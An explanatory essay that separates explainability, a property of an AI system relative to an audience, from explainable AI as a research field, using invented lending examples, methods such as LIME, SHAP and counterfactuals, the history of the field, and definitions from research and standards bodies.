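# Explainability and Explainable AI: A Property of a System and a Field of Research

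## Two notions with similar names

Explainability is a property of an AI system. A system is explainable to a given audience, such as loan applicants or doctors, when those people can understand the reasons for its behaviour well enough for their purpose. Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research in which people develop and study methods for explaining AI systems. A system can be explainable even if nobody has used these methods on it, and using them does not always make a system explainable.

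An imaginary credit union decides on small loans with a computer program that has three rules. It refuses anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past twelve months, refuses anyone whose monthly debt repayments, including the new loan, would exceed a third of their monthly income, and approves everybody else. The rules are printed on the application form, so an applicant who earns $2,400 a month, has missed no payments and already repays $700 a month can work out that a loan costing another $150 a month would be refused, since $850 is more than $800, and that one costing $100 a month would be approved. The managers wrote the rules themselves and used no methods from XAI.

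An online bank makes the same decision with a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The bank's engineers fitted several million of these numbers to the records of past borrowers and added a feature-attribution tool, a product of XAI that scores each input's contribution to the output. Every refused applicant gets a letter with forty lines such as "utilisation of revolving credit: +0.08". No applicant can tell from the letter why the bank refused them or what they would have to change.

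The credit union's system is therefore explainable to its applicants, while the online bank's is not explainable to its own, although only the bank has used anything from XAI. An engineer at the bank may still learn a good deal from the same forty lines. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats explainability as a property whose effect depends on the abilities and expertise of the person receiving the explanation.

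### Three uses of the words

Published definitions mostly follow this division. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define explainability as "the ability for the human user to understand the agent's logic", where the agent is the AI system. This definition describes the property and makes it depend on the user's understanding. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines XAI as the research field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. IEEE's undated overview, *Explainable AI*, defines both terms, XAI as a branch of research and explainability as the property of being able to say why a particular output came about.

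In a third use, "an explainable AI" means a system that has the property. David Gunning of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory use the term this way in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They write that DARPA defines explainable AI as "AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user", describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. "Explainable system" is a clearer name for such a system, because it leaves "explainable AI" to mean the field.

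The third use causes most of the confusion, because a sentence such as "our product uses explainable AI" can refer either to the methods applied to a system or to what some audience can understand about it. The online bank could truthfully say "We applied explainable AI to our credit model," but "Our credit model is an explainable AI" would be false if the audience is the applicants. A reader cannot tell which meaning a vendor intends until the vendor names an audience.

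Related terms add to the difficulty. Interpretability here means how far people can understand a model's workings directly, without a separate explanation. IEEE calls it a stronger property than explainability. Rosenfeld and Richardson observed that many authors nevertheless treat explainability, interpretability and transparency as synonyms, while others give them different meanings without saying so. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses "explainability" and "explainable systems" interchangeably, but it usefully allows that one system may explain another.

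### Models, black boxes and explanations

A trained model is the result of a learning procedure. Engineers supply examples, such as past loans with a record of who repaid, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside a function until its outputs fit the examples. The online bank then uses the function to estimate each new applicant's risk of default from their details, and refuses everyone above a chosen threshold. Nobody wrote down a reason for refusing any type of applicant, so any reasons there are lie in the fitted numbers.

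People call such a model a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the statistician and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a model only solves the problem of secrecy. If the credit union hid its three rules, they would be a black box to applicants until it published them. But applicants to the online bank still wouldn't understand its network if the bank published every number in it, because the network is too complicated.

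An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form that people can read it as its own explanation. IEEE lists shallow decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and regression formulas with a modest number of inputs. Algorithms can learn such models from data. Rudin describes one learned from criminal records that has three rules, uses only age and the number of past crimes, and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. Size matters as much as type. A regression formula with five inputs has the same form as one with five thousand, but no user can take in the longer one. "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced the LIME method described below, makes this point about linear models in general.

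Post hoc methods produce explanations for a model that people cannot read, after it has been trained and without changing it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model is too hard to understand and needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. One piece of software then produces the decision and another produces the explanation. Some post hoc methods are global and describe the model's overall behaviour. Others are local and explain a single output, such as the refusal that an applicant wants explained.

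Feature attribution is the most widespread family of local methods, and LIME and SHAP are its best-known members. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which treats the model as a black box and uses only its outputs. To explain how a classifier sorted one message, LIME makes many copies with some of the words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula may use only a limited number of words, and its coefficients are the explanation. A word's coefficient is positive if the word pushed the output towards the chosen class and negative if it pushed against it. In the paper's medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against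 it.

The formula holds only near the one case, because the model may behave quite differently far from it. Within this limit, it can be revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it sorted 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure cannot be relied on outside the dataset, and what to repair. LIME succeeded here for a developer with the training data at hand.

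SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee treat the model's inputs as the players. The payout is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output, which they call the base value.

An example with invented figures shows the division. Suppose that the bank's network had only two inputs, income and missed payments, that its average estimate is a 20% risk of default, and that its estimate for one applicant is 50%. SHAP has to divide the 30 points between the two inputs. If one knows only this applicant's income, the expected estimate is 30%. If one knows only her missed payments, it is 36%. Adding income first therefore gives income 10 points and leaves 20 for missed payments. Adding missed payments first gives them 16 and leaves 14 for income.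 SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income gets 12 points and missed payments get 18:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ = 20 + 12 + 18 = 50

Here f(x) is the model's output for the applicant, φ₀ is the base value, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of income and missed payments. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning the shares meets three conditions. The shares and the base value must add up to the output. An input that is absent must get a share of zero. If engineers change the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Computing the shares exactly requires the expected output for every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. In practice, software estimates the shares, and the estimates, like LIME's formulas, can be wrong.

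Even if the scores "income 12, missed payments 18" are calculated correctly, they don't show the applicant what she most likely wants to know, which is what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation does this by stating what change in the input would have changed the output, such as "with an income $300 a month higher, you would have been approved". IEEE describes the method as a search for the smallest change that would flip the decision, and judges the result often more useful to the person affected than attribution scores. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 350 works, give another reason for using such examples, which is that people are good at inferring general rules from a few cases. The credit union's applicants can work out counterfactual explanations without a formal method, as did the woman who found that a $100 repayment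 would pass.

All of these explanations can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did to reach its output, regardless of how clear or persuasive the explanation is. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish it from justification, an argument that a decision is correct, which need not have any connection to how the system reached the decision. An explanation model can also match the original model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never receives the person's race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, someone could build an explanation model that reproduces most of the predictions from race alone and prints "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The explanation model would predict the original's outputs fairly accurately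 but misstate how the original produces them. The credit union's rules cannot be unfaithful in this way as long as the program uses the same rules that appear on the form.

### Where the words came from

AI systems were built to explain their reasoning decades before the name XAI existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, was an expert system: it held specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and chained them together to diagnose infections and suggest treatments. Its developers realised early that doctors would not take its conclusions on faith. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the facility they built in response. Whenever the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule being applied. If the request was whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the screen showed this reasoning: the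 organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. The doctor could type WHY again to see what that conclusion was for, or HOW to see where one of the facts had come from, which was sometimes the doctor's own earlier entry.

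The facility translated the program's own rules and a record of the consultation into English, so its explanations were faithful in a way that a post hoc approximation is not. However, Gunning and Aha later wrote that these early systems fell short of what users needed in order to understand them, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not by itself an adequate explanation.

The term "Explainable AI" began as the name of a feature in a computer game and only later became the name of a field. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the first use of the abbreviation "XAI" to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The game, Full Spectrum Command, trained US Army officers to lead a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the officer could use the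 "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature to replay the action, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon, such as what its mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The software answered by filling in a prepared sentence from its log.

Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that the feature could report that a platoon would secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but could not explain why that order mattered, because nobody had put the reason into the system. Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units, but the developers removed those explanations, partly to keep officers' attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers rated its training value as high. The results included nothing about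 the XAI feature, so the first system to carry the name came without evidence that its explanations helped anyone understand it.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* credits DARPA with making the term "explainable AI" popular among researchers. The agency's programme manager, Gunning (2016), presented the plan to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argued that machine learning had become the core of new AI applications and that its models were opaque to the people who had to rely on them. His slides listed questions a user would want to ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". The programme was to produce learning techniques whose models people could understand better, without a loss of performance, and combine these with good explanation interfaces so that end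 users could understand the systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them.

DARPA foresaw three approaches to explainable AI. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks to learn features people can understand. "Interpretable models" meant learning models with a more readable structure, such as rule lists. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate model that people can follow; Gunning and Aha's example was LIME. XAI in DARPA's sense therefore covers both post hoc methods and simple models, if the simple models come out of the research. The credit union's rules look like the output of a rule-list algorithm, but they fall outside this sense because its managers did not use one.

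Work began in May 2017 with eleven teams on models and interfaces and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha wrote that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that one has to judge explanations by how they help users, which takes experiments with people. Their evaluation plan compared users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that offered no explanations.

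The programme ended in 2021, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They had managed, evaluated or advised the programme, so their view that it made a significant contribution is a self-assessment. They credited it with new techniques, a public software toolkit and a better understanding of how explanation works between people and machines. About 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. They also reported evidence that work on explanation can improve a model's performance, although the programme had started by assuming a tension between the two. In the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the later programme manager, gives the example of a technique built on explanation algorithms that raised an image classifier's accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points on three datasets. The technique checked the evidence behind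 each classification against the evidence from training. No person read an explanation at any stage, so this success for the research field did not change users' understanding of the classifier.

In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues acknowledged that the psychology team had to give up its plan for a computational model of explanation. They also reported that no universal solution had emerged, because different users need different explanations, and that how to measure an explanation's effectiveness was still an open problem. According to Turek's summary of the user studies, people preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the eleven teams, reported in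 *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often hold on to them.

### Two inferences that fail

The online bank's marketing department would like customers to infer that the system is explainable because XAI was applied to it. That inference requires at least two further claims: that the explanations are faithful to what the network did, and that applicants understand them well enough to act on them, for example by contesting a refusal or applying again with better prospects. The forty-line letter fails on the second claim, whether or not it is faithful. A letter in plain English could misrepresent what the network did while every applicant felt well informed, which is arguably worse because nobody would complain.

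XAI can still make a system explainable. If the bank replaced its forty lines with one correct counterfactual explanation, many applicants might learn what they need for a new application. If they did, XAI would have made the system explainable to them for that purpose. Buying a tool does not establish this, because it depends on what the applicants learn.

The opposite inference, "no XAI was applied, so the system is not explainable", gets less attention but can do as much harm. A public body that buys lending software might require every bidder to show that it uses an XAI method, which would admit the online bank's network and exclude the credit union's three rules. Counting interpretable models as XAI, as DARPA did, would admit the credit union, but it would also admit a list of three thousand rules, which has the same form and which no applicant could follow. The credit union's system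 is explainable because its applicants can read the rules, apply them to their own figures and get the answer that the program will give.

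## Stating what a claim of explainability says

The claim "our credit model is explainable" is incomplete, just as "this ladder is long enough" is incomplete without saying what the ladder has to reach. To check the claim about the model, one has to know what people can understand about it, which people, in what situation, and with whose help.

Researchers often leave explainability undefined. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that only 56 defined the term, even implicitly. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) notes that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. The paper approaches the problem through requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines what a system must do and how well. A non-functional requirement is a quality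 the system must have, such as speed or security, rather than a task it must perform. Engineers need an exact definition to write such a quality into a specification, and several have proposed one for explainability.

### Four definitions

Bohlender and Köhl (2019) conclude in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* that a system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it and to some group of people. Their example is a car's navigation system that has to find the quickest way home. It sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer can find the reason for the detour in the message log. The average driver cannot, but would understand a symbol on the map at the site of the accident.

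On this account, something is an explanation for a group if any representative member who takes it in comes to understand the aspect in question. Because the member must be representative, a symbol on a map can still be an explanation for drivers even if one driver never learned to read maps. A system is explainable if there is some means of producing such an explanation, which can be the system itself, another system, a human expert or a printed manual.

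Köhl and colleagues add context to the definition, calling a system explainable if and only if some means can produce an explanation for a target group in a given context. They also separate the thing to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, from the aspect of it that puzzles people. For example, a refusal by the online bank is one explanandum with several aspects, such as which details counted against the applicant and why the bank asked for them.

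Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. By their definition, a system is explainable if an "explainer" can give an addressee information that enables the addressee to understand an aspect of the system in a given context. This definition is practical because it depends on the addressee's understanding, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and usability tests. They also collected the ways other authors had filled in each part of the definition. The aspects included a system's internal parameters, reasoning, intentions, individual decisions and accuracy. The people concerned fell into five classes: users, developers, deployers, regulators and affected parties. In lending, the loan officer who reads the output is a user, while the applicant is an affected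 party who may never see the system.

*A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) adopts Köhl and colleagues' definition and makes it more measurable. In its example, a hospital robot and a nurse both need the same medical kit in an emergency, and the nurse wants to know when it is worth racing the robot for it. The context consists of quantities that sensors can record, such as the robot's battery charge and both racers' speeds and starting positions. An explanation might show that a fast robot lowers the nurse's chances of winning only from certain positions and at certain charge levels.

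Chazette and colleagues use "context" to mean the situation of the person who needs to understand, including time pressure and what is at stake, while Bersani and colleagues use it to mean the conditions in which the robot acted. A claim needs both, and the most recent of the four definitions, proposed by Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger in *In Terms of Explainability*, separates them. Their example is a man who tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. He later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. The failed order and the explanation happened at different times, in different circumstances and through different systems, so the definition has one context for the event and another for the explanation. It also includes a goal that the explanation should serve.

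Leue and his co-authors overstate the novelty of separating the explaining system from the explained one. They present it as a change from all existing definitions, but Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system or a human expert to do the explaining, as had Bersani and colleagues. They also apply "explainable" to two different systems. Their formal definition applies it to the system that produces the explanation, which would be Bob's phone app, while their list of requirements applies it to the system being explained, the coffee machine. The second use is the ordinary one. A bank that buys a separate attribution tool should make sure that the seller is using "explainable" to describe the bank's network and not the tool.

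| Definition | What people are to understand | Audience | Who or what explains | Further elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | An aspect of the explanandum | A target group | Any means able to produce the explanation | Context |
| Chazette and colleagues | An aspect of the system | An addressee | An explainer, described as a system or part of one | Context |
| Bersani and colleagues | A phenomenon in the system | A group of stakeholders | A means inside or outside the system | Measurable operating context; a separate quality threshold |
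| *In Terms of Explainability* | A phenomenon in the explained system | A target group | A system that may differ from the explained one | A goal; one context for the event and one for the explanation |

The definitions also differ in how much an explanation has to achieve. Köhl and colleagues require it to make the group understand, while Leue and his co-authors require only that it contribute to the group's understanding. One useful line among the forty in the online bank's letter would contribute something, so under the weaker definition almost any true and relevant information would count as an explanation. That definition becomes a meaningful test only when the goal includes how much understanding is enough.

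### The international standard and NIST's principles

Standards bodies have addressed part of this. The current international definition is in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification (TS 6254) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. A note adds that the methods for achieving explainability include ways of enabling people to interpret a system, as well as ways of producing explanations. The credit union's printed rules therefore qualify, although no software generates an explanation from them.

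An older standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defined explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The online bank could argue that its network meets this definition, because the forty lines express the factors and some humans, the bank's engineers, understand them. Under the 2025 wording, the bank would have to name the audience, and the claim would fail if it named the applicants. The newer definition still omits the context and the means, so anyone who relies on it has to add them.

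The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a different approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose that any system meant to be explainable should satisfy four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended understand it.
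- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough of its output.

Phillips and colleagues illustrate Knowledge Limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird instead of naming a species. This is a sensible requirement for a classifier, but it has less to do with understanding than the other principles do. The credit union's program cannot recognise an application its rules were not designed for, such as one from a self-employed person whose income changes every month. It arguably fails Knowledge Limits, yet every applicant can understand why it decides as it does. A buyer who wants this safeguard should ask for it separately.

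The report also uses "explainable AI" for both a property and the research field. Near the beginning, Phillips and colleagues list it among the properties that characterise trust in AI systems, and a few pages later write of "the field of explainable AI".

### One credit model and two audiences

In the following invented example, the online bank's head of risk says "our credit model is explainable" first to the bank's own validator and then to an applicant the bank has refused.

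The validator did not build the network, and she has to decide whether the bank may use it for another year. She wants to know which inputs drive its risk estimates and whether any of them does so for a bad reason. She has three weeks, the training data, the feature-attribution tool and permission to run the network on altered records. When she applies the tool to 5,000 past applications, she finds that for some existing customers a large share of the estimate comes from the number of telephone numbers on file. She learns that the collections department adds a number whenever it chases a late payment, so this input partly reflects the bank's own debt collection. When she sets the field to one for all these customers and runs the network again, their average estimated risk falls from 31% to 24%. The head of risk's statement is true for her, because she now knows what the network does with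 this input, why it does so and what will happen if the engineers remove it.

The applicant wants to know what she would have to change before applying again. She has the letter, half an hour and no access to the network. The largest of the forty scores is "utilisation of revolving credit: +0.08", which means her card balances raised her estimated risk by eight percentage points. She cannot work out from this, or from any attribution score, how much paying off the cards would lower her risk. The letter also leaves out her total estimate (27%) and the threshold for refusal (25%). She cannot name one change that would have got her the loan, so the statement is false for her.

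Both women relied on the same network and the same tool. Either result could be reversed by changing a single element:

- The context: with one afternoon and no training data, the validator would have seen the large share but would not have learned where it came from.
- The means: if the applicant could telephone an employee who reran the network with altered figures, she might hear that card balances $900 lower would have brought her down to 24%. The system would then be explainable to her for the purpose of applying again.
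- The aspect: if she only wanted to know whether the bank had confused her with somebody else, a letter that listed the data it had used would be enough. She could spot a missed payment that was not hers without understanding a single score.

The two women were also asking about different systems. The validator asked about the network, which only estimates risk, while the applicant asked about a refusal, which also depends on the threshold. If the bank's credit committee had lowered the threshold from 30% to 25% the week before, an applicant with identical figures would have got a loan before the change, and no explanation of the network would show why the outcomes differed.

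The bank may have good reasons for telling the applicant less than it tells the validator. Chazette and colleagues found that explanations can harm privacy, security and trade secrets, and can help people game a system. Those reasons might justify leaving the system unexplainable to applicants, but they do not entitle the bank to tell applicants that the system is explainable because the validator found it so.

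### Whether the explanation has to be correct

Now suppose the bank replaces the forty lines with one sentence, "Your income was too low." The applicant understands it at once, but it is false, because her card balances, not her income, put her over the threshold. She finds a better-paid job and reapplies, and the bank refuses her again.

The sentence satisfies NIST's Explanation principle, which Phillips and colleagues describe as independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative or intelligible. It also satisfies Meaningful, because she understands it. It fails only Explanation Accuracy. Separating the principles helps an assessor report exactly what is wrong with an explanation, but it also allows a vendor to advertise "explanations in line with NIST's principles" when the product meets only some of them.

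*In Terms of Explainability* makes correctness part of the definition. It first describes an explanation as information that contributes to understanding, then revises this to require that the information be "provably correct" and its contribution measurable. It argues that people want explanations to serve goals such as trust, which false information cannot properly serve. For example, the driver of an emergency vehicle who asks a traffic system how to get through a crowded junction has to be able to rely on the answer. The paper concedes in its conclusion that something can be an explanation without meeting these conditions, but defends them because explanations based on false information are undesirable.

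Requiring proof is also too demanding for most systems that learn from data. Under the paper's definition, the explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and the paper acknowledges that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem. SHAP scores for a large network are usually estimates, and a letter based on such estimates would not meet the definition even if every score were accurate to within a hundredth of a point.

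Bohlender and Köhl reach the same result in a better way, by distinguishing between understanding something and only feeling that one does. The applicant who believes she was refused because her income was too low feels that she understands the refusal, but she does not, as she finds out when she applies again. A definition that requires understanding therefore excludes explanations that are false about the matter in question, and it needs no separate condition of correctness. The same holds for ISO/IEC's wording, since people cannot comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour by believing in reasons that played no part in it.

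A short explanation can leave out much of how a system works without misrepresenting it. Phillips and colleagues point out that a professor of neuroscience explains a finding differently to a colleague, to an undergraduate, and to friends and parents. They also discuss the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which rightly omits the reasons for the warning because people have to act quickly. "Your card balances were too high" omits thirty-nine inputs, but it is still a good explanation if lower balances would have got the applicant her loan. A claim of explainability should therefore say what the explanation has to get right for its purpose and what it may leave out, but it does not need to promise a proof.

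### Whether explainability comes in degrees

A definition that uses "if and only if" makes explainability a yes-or-no property. Other authors treat it as a matter of degree. According to Phillips and colleagues, a system may count as more explainable if it can generate more than one type of explanation. TS 6254 has an annex on the "extent of explainability".

Bersani and colleagues propose four levels of explainability. At level 1, the system ignores anything that might need explaining. At level 2, it collects data on the conditions that could matter. At level 3, it explains single events, and at level 4 it also explains its average behaviour. The scale is useful to engineers planning what to build, but it is a poor guide to what an audience understands. The refused applicant needs an explanation of one event, so a move from level 3 to level 4 would not help her. Counting types of explanation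 has the same weakness. The bank could add a bar chart and a coloured map to the forty scores, giving her three types of explanation, without her understanding any of them.

Degrees and a yes-or-no answer are compatible, in the way that an exam has both marks and a pass mark. Bersani and colleagues write the requirement as

Q ≥ ε

where Q is the measured quality of an explanation and ε is a minimum that the stakeholders choose. They suggest two ways to obtain Q. The nurse could rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of 4 as the minimum. Alternatively, engineers could generate several explanations of the same case and calculate how much they vary, so that Q is high when they agree.

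Neither measures understanding. A rating records how good the explanations seem to the nurse, and Bohlender and Köhl warn against relying on that impression. Agreement shows that the explanations are stable, but ten programs can agree on the wrong cause. A better measure is the share of the audience who can do what they need the explanation for. Suppose that 12 out of 100 refused applicants can name a change that would have secured approval when they have only the letter, and 81 can when they have also talked to the employee by telephone. The system has become more explainable to applicants. Whether it is explainable enough to be called explainable depends on the minimum share, which the bank should choose before it sees the results.

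A single score for all audiences would have no clear meaning. If 90% of validators and 12% of applicants can do what they need to do, the average of 51% doesn't describe either group.

### Whether every computation is explainable anyway

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks, however large, are already explainable. If this is right, the bank's claim is true but trivial.

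Their argument starts from accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological account, a person explains an event by deducing it from at least one law together with particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near. Adding the distance, the friction and more detailed laws of force makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction, so the rolling of the ball is as explainable as before. Erasmus and colleagues make the same case for three other accounts, which explain events by statistical laws, by causal processes or by mechanisms. They conclude that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the event less explainable.

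They then apply this to an eighteen-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. To explain why it put an image in a certain class, one lists the numbers that encode the image, all the weights in the network, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. The class then follows by arithmetic. The same method would explain every refusal by the online bank.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that such a list would be hard to understand. They argue that a complex explanation is still an explanation, even if it is harder to understand, and that many people who call for explainability should be asking for explanations they can understand. They call turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand "interpretation". To the objection that an explanation has to suit its audience, they reply that people can choose whichever account of explanation fits their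 aims without making the audience part of what an explanation is. They add that separating explanation from understanding shows that the difficulty with neural networks is in understanding the explanations.

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, a paper on artificial neural networks (ANNs), Prasetya objects that an influential account of explanation, the unificationist account, was left out. It holds that to explain is to derive many kinds of facts from a few principles, as physicists do when they derive the motions of planets, projectiles and tides from Newton's laws. The mammogram network needs a huge number of weights as premises, and all its conclusions are about breast tissue, so on this account complexity does count against an explanation, and the network is not explainable. Prasetya recommends asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, instead of whether they are.

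One can judge the bank's claim without settling which account is right. Bohlender and Köhl's definition avoids the trivial reading because it requires more than an explanation that exists in theory. Some means must be able to produce the explanation, and the group must understand the matter after taking it in. If the network has five million weights, an applicant reading one per second nonstop would need 58 days and still not know what to change. The claim "explainable to refused applicants, as regards what they would have to change" can therefore be false, and the online bank's version of it is false.

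Erasmus and colleagues would presumably agree about the applicant and say that she lacks understanding. They disagree with the requirements engineers mostly about which word to use. Their argument is still useful against a vendor who claims that a network is too complex to explain. The vendor has a complete account of how each output came about, but customers lack a version they can follow, which the vendor can try to provide.

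### A form for any claim

Anyone can turn a claim of explainability into something testable by filling in this sentence:

> In [context], [system] is explainable to [audience] with respect to [aspect] through [means], so that they can [purpose]. The explanation is correct about [content], and at least [share] of the audience can [task] after receiving it.

| Entry | What to write | An answer too vague to test |
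|---|---|---|
| System | The exact thing explained: the model alone, or the whole decision with its thresholds and any staff involved | "Our AI" |
| Audience | The group, and what its members can be expected to know | "All stakeholders" |
| Aspect | The question that the audience wants answered | "How it works" |
| Purpose | What they will do with the answer | "To build trust" |
| Context | The time, data and access they have, and the cases covered | "In everyday use" |
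| Means | Who or what gives the explanation, and how the audience obtains it | "State-of-the-art XAI" |
| Content | What the explanation must get right, and what it may omit | "Accurate insights" |
| Share and task | What people must be able to do, and how many of them, decided in advance | "Users found it helpful" |

The entry for the means should describe how people obtain the explanation, because Bohlender and Köhl's definition requires only that the means be able to produce one. They acknowledge the objection that this is too weak if people who ask for an explanation don't get one. For example, an employee who could rerun the network can't help an applicant if the bank never gives out the number to call.

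The credit union could complete the form like this: "Our loan program is explainable to applicants with respect to whether it would approve a given loan, so that they can decide how much to apply for, at home and before applying, by means of the three rules on the application form. The rules are complete and are the ones the program uses, and at least nine applicants in ten can predict the decision from their own figures after reading them." The managers already know enough to write all of this except "nine in ten". To check that figure, they would have to give the application form to some applicants and compare their predictions with the program's decisions.

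## How interpretability researchers use the terms

Vendors who have to back up a claim of explainability often cite research papers, but researchers don't agree on how to use the terms. Some use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others treat them almost as opposites. Many also use the same word for a property of a system in one sentence and for a field of research in the next.

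### One property or two

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 specialists in language-processing software, five at universities and ten in industry, to define explainability and interpretability. Seven said the words are interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's output, regardless of its inner workings, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself. At least two people therefore called the words interchangeable but still tied explainability to outputs. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, but the researchers in it used the terms less consistently than the practitioners did, so academic authors may not choose between the words carefully.

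Published work is just as divided. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, cites three works that separate the two notions and five that use the words interchangeably or treat the difference as secondary.

Those who separate the two terms often do so in the same way as the ten interviewees. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper written for industry, links interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) calls the two "conceptually different properties of a system" and defines explainability as the ability to provide a reason for an output after the fact. Each module of its system for rating the credibility of web domains gives a justification for its result, but the developers did not evaluate how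 good the justifications are, and the definition does not require them to. The online bank's forty-line letter would also meet this definition, so the property it describes is much weaker than the one ISO/IEC defines.

Rudin separates the words more sharply. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can understand it, and uses "explainable machine learning" for the practice of building a second model to explain a black box. In her usage, the credit union's rules are interpretable, and the online bank's network with its attribution tool is explainable machine learning. She uses "explainable" more as a warning than as praise, as part of a wider argument for simple models. She also proposes that researchers call the second model's output a "summary of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than an explanation, because it only shows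 how predictions relate to inputs.

Few researchers have adopted Rudin's vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that machine-learning researchers no longer distinguish between the meanings of "explanation" and "interpretation". *Transparent AI* and the works on Zhong's list show that this is an overstatement, but a reader who finds "explainable" in a recent paper can't assume that it is used in Rudin's sense.

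### Lipton's several properties

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" does not name a single property at all. He divided the ideas behind it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model once engineers have trained it. Transparency takes three forms:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
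- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation in the model has a meaning that people can grasp by itself.
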